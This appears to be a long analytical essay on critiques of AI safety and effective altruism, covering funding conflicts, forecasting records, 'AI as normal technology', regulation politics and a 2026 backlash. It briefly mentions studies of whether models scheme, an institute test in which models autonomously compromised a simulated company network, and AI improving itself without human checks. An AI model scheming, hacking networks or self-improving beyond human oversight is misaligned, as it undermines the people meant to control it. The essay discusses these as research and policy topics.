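Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains no more than half of what AI companies do. Google invested in DeepMind to make money, but DeepMind's founders started it because they believed superintelligence would transform the world. This fairly explains why some laboratories exist, and it supports the complaint that people worried about AI helped to start the race. It explains less about companies such as Microsoft, which joined the race once there was money to be made.

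In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything, since it covers a "loosely connected group of beliefs". Someone who donates a tenth of their income for malaria nets may not want to live forever or colonise space. To explain a particular decision, a historian would need to show which of these beliefs the decision-maker held and how they affected the choice.

Most of this critique doesn't bear on whether a safety technique works. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which works whatever he believed. Likewise, the error rate of a probe that detects requests for weapons doesn't depend on its inventor's values. Researchers' values matter more when they choose the goal. Someone who cares mainly about extinction may test a chatbot for power-seeking and never ask whether it gives worse advice to women. Researchers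 can check for such harms directly, as they did with InstructGPT, though a bad result wouldn't show that ideology had caused it.

Gebru and Torres also propose that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build one system that can do everything. A program that reads chest X-rays has a known kind of input and a short list of possible answers, so testers can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Nobody can list everything that people will ask a general chatbot, and RLHF, AI feedback and filters all try to deal with that problem after a company has created it. Even if these techniques work quite well, not building such a general system may be the better choice. Safety researchers who take AGI as given are poorly placed to notice this. But companies already sell general systems to more than a billion people, and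 techniques for making those systems safer are useful even to people who wish the systems didn't exist.

### Too close to the companies?

Other critics share the fear of superintelligence but think effective altruists are too comfortable with the companies building it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has also become too open to handing the future to AI, and wants people with humanist values to lead instead. Torres agrees that the movement is too close to the companies, but agrees with Williams on little else. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock-market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars.

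Critics such as Raji think effective altruists exaggerate the danger of future AI, while Williams thinks they won't do enough to stop it. Both could still be right about the conflict of interest. An organisation that hopes for gifts of Anthropic shares loses money if governments halt the development of more powerful models, however sincerely its staff want to reduce risk. Personal ties add to the problem. Transformer reported that Christiano, while head of safety at the American government's testing centre, was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the field he came from. Its sources said people generally handled such tensions in good faith, but the arrangement still looks like a conflict of interest.

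So far, people in the network have been willing to criticise companies' methods but less effective at stopping anything. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board didn't keep the company from focusing on commercial products, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause despite employing many people who fear the technology. A campaigner with no ties to either company might have done no better, because the companies would face the same competition regardless of who objected. But that campaigner could at least demand a ban without asking colleagues to give up their jobs and shares.

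Company money can also distort research in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff needed much less evidence to publish claims about how good AI would be than to discuss its dangers. Another said company reviewers mostly objected to how papers would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Philanthropists who fear AI may reward alarming results while companies discourage them. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different researchers and questions.

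### How to detect distortion

Medicine has a well-established way to look for this kind of bias. Reviewers collect trials of similar drugs, sort them by who paid, and compare the results. They have found that trials paid for by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety research.

A reviewer could start with studies of one question, such as whether current models scheme or whether a training method reduces deception. People who didn't know who had funded each study would rate how alarming or favourable its result was. The reviewer would then compare work funded by effective altruists, companies, governments and ordinary science agencies. If 60% of one group's papers reported an alarming result and 45% of another's did, the reviewer would need about 170 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting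 the difference. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of only 120 safety papers, on all subjects, at the three leading conferences since 2019. The reviewer would therefore have to include preprints and forum posts, or accept being able to detect only larger differences.

Even a clear difference might have an innocent explanation. Funders may choose researchers who already hold certain views, or who work on models more likely to misbehave. The reviewer could partly address this by giving teams with opposite expectations the same models and instructions, and having them agree in advance on what would count as scheming. If the sceptics found much less scheming, the researchers' expectations would be affecting the results.

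The collapse of FTX in November 2022 could help test whether funding changes what people study, because dozens of researchers lost a funder for reasons unrelated to their work. Someone could compare their papers from before and after the collapse with those of similar researchers whose funding continued. If the researchers who lost funding soon moved to other subjects, the money had probably been keeping them on their earlier ones. If most of them continued the same work for a different employer, the funder had mainly found people who already wanted to do it.

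## Are the field's warnings part of AI hype?

When a company warns that its product could end civilisation, it also tells people how powerful the product is, and critics have long suspected that such warnings are a kind of publicity. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a new technology and merely turns the promises into threats. A Vice podcast applied the idea to fears that AI will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, goes further. It describes people who fear superintelligence and people who promote it as two sides of the same coin, because both believe in machines far more capable than any that companies have built.

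Critics who call the warnings hype may be making any of four accusations, and each leads to a different prediction:

- The warnings exaggerate what AI can do. People who issue them should then predict more progress than actually happens.
- They advertise the companies that issue them. Companies should then warn when it pays and go quiet when it costs them something, and staff with nothing to sell should be calmer than their employers.
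- They help large companies win rules that keep out smaller rivals. The large companies should then want much the same rules.
- They draw attention away from harm that AI already does. People who hear about catastrophe should then care less about bias, fraud or lost jobs.

### Have the warnings exaggerated what AI can do?

Some of the field's warnings have been exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. One false alarm can't show that the field usually exaggerates, so forecasts registered in advance are a better test.

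In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology.

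Few of these people were AI safety campaigners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a more direct test, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If worried people exaggerate, this group should have aimed too high. These are most of the numerical questions:

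| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
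| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters overestimated software and public concern, and underestimated hacking, computer tasks and revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated models' test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high". OpenAI did raise it, but a critic can fairly discount that result because OpenAI decides the rating.

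The best-known scenario has a more mixed record. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% predicted in the scenario, and AI was speeding up research less than the forecasters had expected. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

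The same forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in April 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution to AI progress five months ahead of the scenario. It relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, for which the same calculation gives a range from 1.2 to 2.4. That range runs from AI being a useful tool to AI having changed the field. Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions are responding to evidence, but no single date deserves much weight.

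In mid-2026, a member of effective altruism's online forum graded another famous forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Three of its eight main predictions were on track, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade, was clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

The 2023 warnings that AI might become a dangerous hacker weren't exaggerated. That year Shevlane and colleagues listed hacking among the abilities that could make a model dangerous. No model took over even a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute until April 2026. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a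 setup error gave them extra access at the start.

People who correctly predict what AI can do aren't necessarily right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. This limits an argument made in 2026 by a former Vox journalist now at Coefficient Giving. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he wrote that fears about AI were distracting the movement from helping the poor. He now thinks he was obviously wrong, and he trusts the people who predicted rapid progress much more than he did then.

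One commenter, who had also dismissed AI progress, accepted that the field had been right about it. But the commenter saw no strong evidence that the field had made AI less dangerous, and thought films such as *The Terminator* had spread the idea of hostile machines long before the field did. Another replied that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That reasonably explains the lack of evidence, but the field's most important claim, that its work makes AI less dangerous, remains untested.

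### AI as a normal technology

People can doubt the warnings without denying that AI is improving quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their book *AI Snake Oil*, set out the leading alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider AI normal in the way electricity and the internet are. It may transform the economy, but people and institutions need time to work out how to use it. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. They added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

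In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that the framework holds until some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it.

In September Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that they had skipped several steps. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the process they belong to. Even an automated process may not bring faster progress, and faster progress may not lead to still faster progress. In software, his example, AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster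 and still need engineers. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over.

About six weeks later, METR published an estimate that AI accounted for most of a large speed-up at one company. This is some evidence against Narayanan's view but doesn't refute it, since he also argues that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down. His view is also closer to the safety field's than the word "normal" suggests, because he thinks governments should consider regulating a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people checking the process.

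The blogger Dan Williams (2026) takes a similar position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly or transform the world within a few years. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale, and he says that AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He argues that because none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, sceptics have to allow that the people giving the warnings may be right. Some critics of AI reject this middle position. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label as well.

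Bender and Hanna's critique has aged the worst of the original critiques, because it depends most on AI being unable to do much. Vinsel's has aged better, because he objected to critics taking a seller's word for what a product will do, which is a bad habit even when the product turns out to work.

### Do warnings sell AI?

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects talk of an intelligence explosion with Anthropic's stock-market listing. METR published its estimate, with Anthropic's redactions, two weeks before the shares began trading. An investor who believed AI was speeding up its own development had a reason to pay more for the shares, but couldn't check the claim.

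The motive is real, but it is hard to show that warnings bring in much money. The leading companies' combined revenue rate grew nearly fivefold during 2025, but their products also became much more useful that year. Customers who pay for computer code have a reason to buy it whether or not they believe the program could be deadly.

Warnings from people with nothing to sell are a better test of whether the field is hyping AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He posted that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment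 science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Few marketing departments would choose that message ten weeks before a share sale, and it is much easier to explain if Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The reaction of Anthropic's chief executive is more ambiguous, because a company that agrees with an accusation gets credit for honesty without having to stop what it is accused of. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building.

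OpenAI also gave up a planned product out of caution when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, and Axios later reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly. The shelved model is better evidence of sincerity than the inquiry, because OpenAI chose to hold the model back and neither company chose to be investigated. The inquiry does show that a reputation for dangerous products can harm a company. Neither example rules out a commercial motive, since a company may accept a delay to avoid a worse scandal.

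A warning can be both sincere and self-interested. A locksmith who warns a town that burglars have learned to open ordinary locks may be right, and the warning will also sell locks. Customers would still have to test the locksmith's new lock to find out whether it is any good. Likewise, whether a forecast about AI is correct or profitable doesn't show whether RLHF or a safety filter works.

### Do warnings win rules that favour large companies?

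Vice President JD Vance made the best-known political version of this accusation at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes his suggestion that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. The large company may gain more from losing a rival than it spends on complying. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small developers, as California did by applying its 2026 law only to large ones. The exemption doesn't help a company just large enough to be covered.

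The leading AI companies are divided over regulation. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict regulation. A rival group that favours regulation expected some of its money to come from Anthropic's executives and employees. This division counts against the idea that the companies share a scheme to protect themselves through fear, because they should then be lobbying for much the same rules. But a single company could still be seeking rules that suit it. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and tests its models, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to comply with than for a competitor that does neither.

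Vance's colleagues also reconsidered their contempt for AI safety somewhat because of a new frontier model, according to Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Companies may have encouraged them, but the officials were reacting to what the model could do, which security agencies can test themselves.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. In another experiment, with 3,467 British adults, human extinction was the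 AI harm that made people least willing to act.

Worrying about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make voters worry less about AI's other harms. But the experiments don't cover legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. Raji feared that Congress would neglect bias and misinformation, and nobody has measured how extinction warnings affect the priorities of legislators or funders.

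Vinsel has made a related complaint about the critics. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises his 2024 argument that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest fashionable invention, before many people use it, instead of the things already hurting people. By that standard, a scholar who spends years refuting predictions of superintelligence is also choosing a subject because of hype.

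### The backlash of September 2026

The Trump administration's quarrel with the field began before Coxon resigned. In November 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex". Fortune (2025) explained that the "propaganda money" Sacks complained about came largely from effective altruists.

The attacks became much more frequent after Coxon's posts. Forlini reports that the Defense Department called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, a senior official there, called the movement's ideology dangerous. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Forlini suggests two practical motives for resisting regulation, the race with China and the risk that a slowdown in AI would bring down the stock market. The movement is also an easy political target, since about 70% of the members who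 answered a 2024 survey were on the left.

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was spreading the attacks on social media. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by Model Republic on 25 September, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts. He identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

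Johnston concluded that an overlapping network tied to the White House, the AI industry and the industry's political groups had produced or amplified much of this material. The network included two industry-linked groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of the political campaigning. He also found prolific critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

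Johnston's analysis shows that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were among the loudest critics, but it is weaker evidence that anyone coordinated them. He searched for hostile posts and then studied the accounts that wrote them, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from the industry. People reacting separately to the same news would also produce a sudden rise in criticism after a post with 173 million views. Similar wording is better evidence of coordination. In January, Johnston had found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced chips from China (*Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, 2026).

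The safety field has political operations of its own, as Johnston acknowledges. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that leaders of the Center for AI Safety discussed creating a conservative campaign, Humans First, with an activist named Allen. Allen thought their warnings were a good basis for a movement even if they were exaggerated. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the campaign a fake grassroots movement and a "censorship vehicle". There is good evidence that the centre helped start the campaign, and supporters deserved to know that. But an organised campaign can attract people who sincerely agree with it, and starting one isn't censorship.

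Both sides have mostly asked who is paying whom. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither these facts nor Johnston's findings about the industry's money show whether METR's measurements are right.

It isn't clear whether the campaign has worked. Johnston thought it was succeeding in many ways, because several politicians and the White House had taken up its arguments. Forlini thought hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll can't show a change, and Coxon's posts could have raised the figure whatever the White House said.
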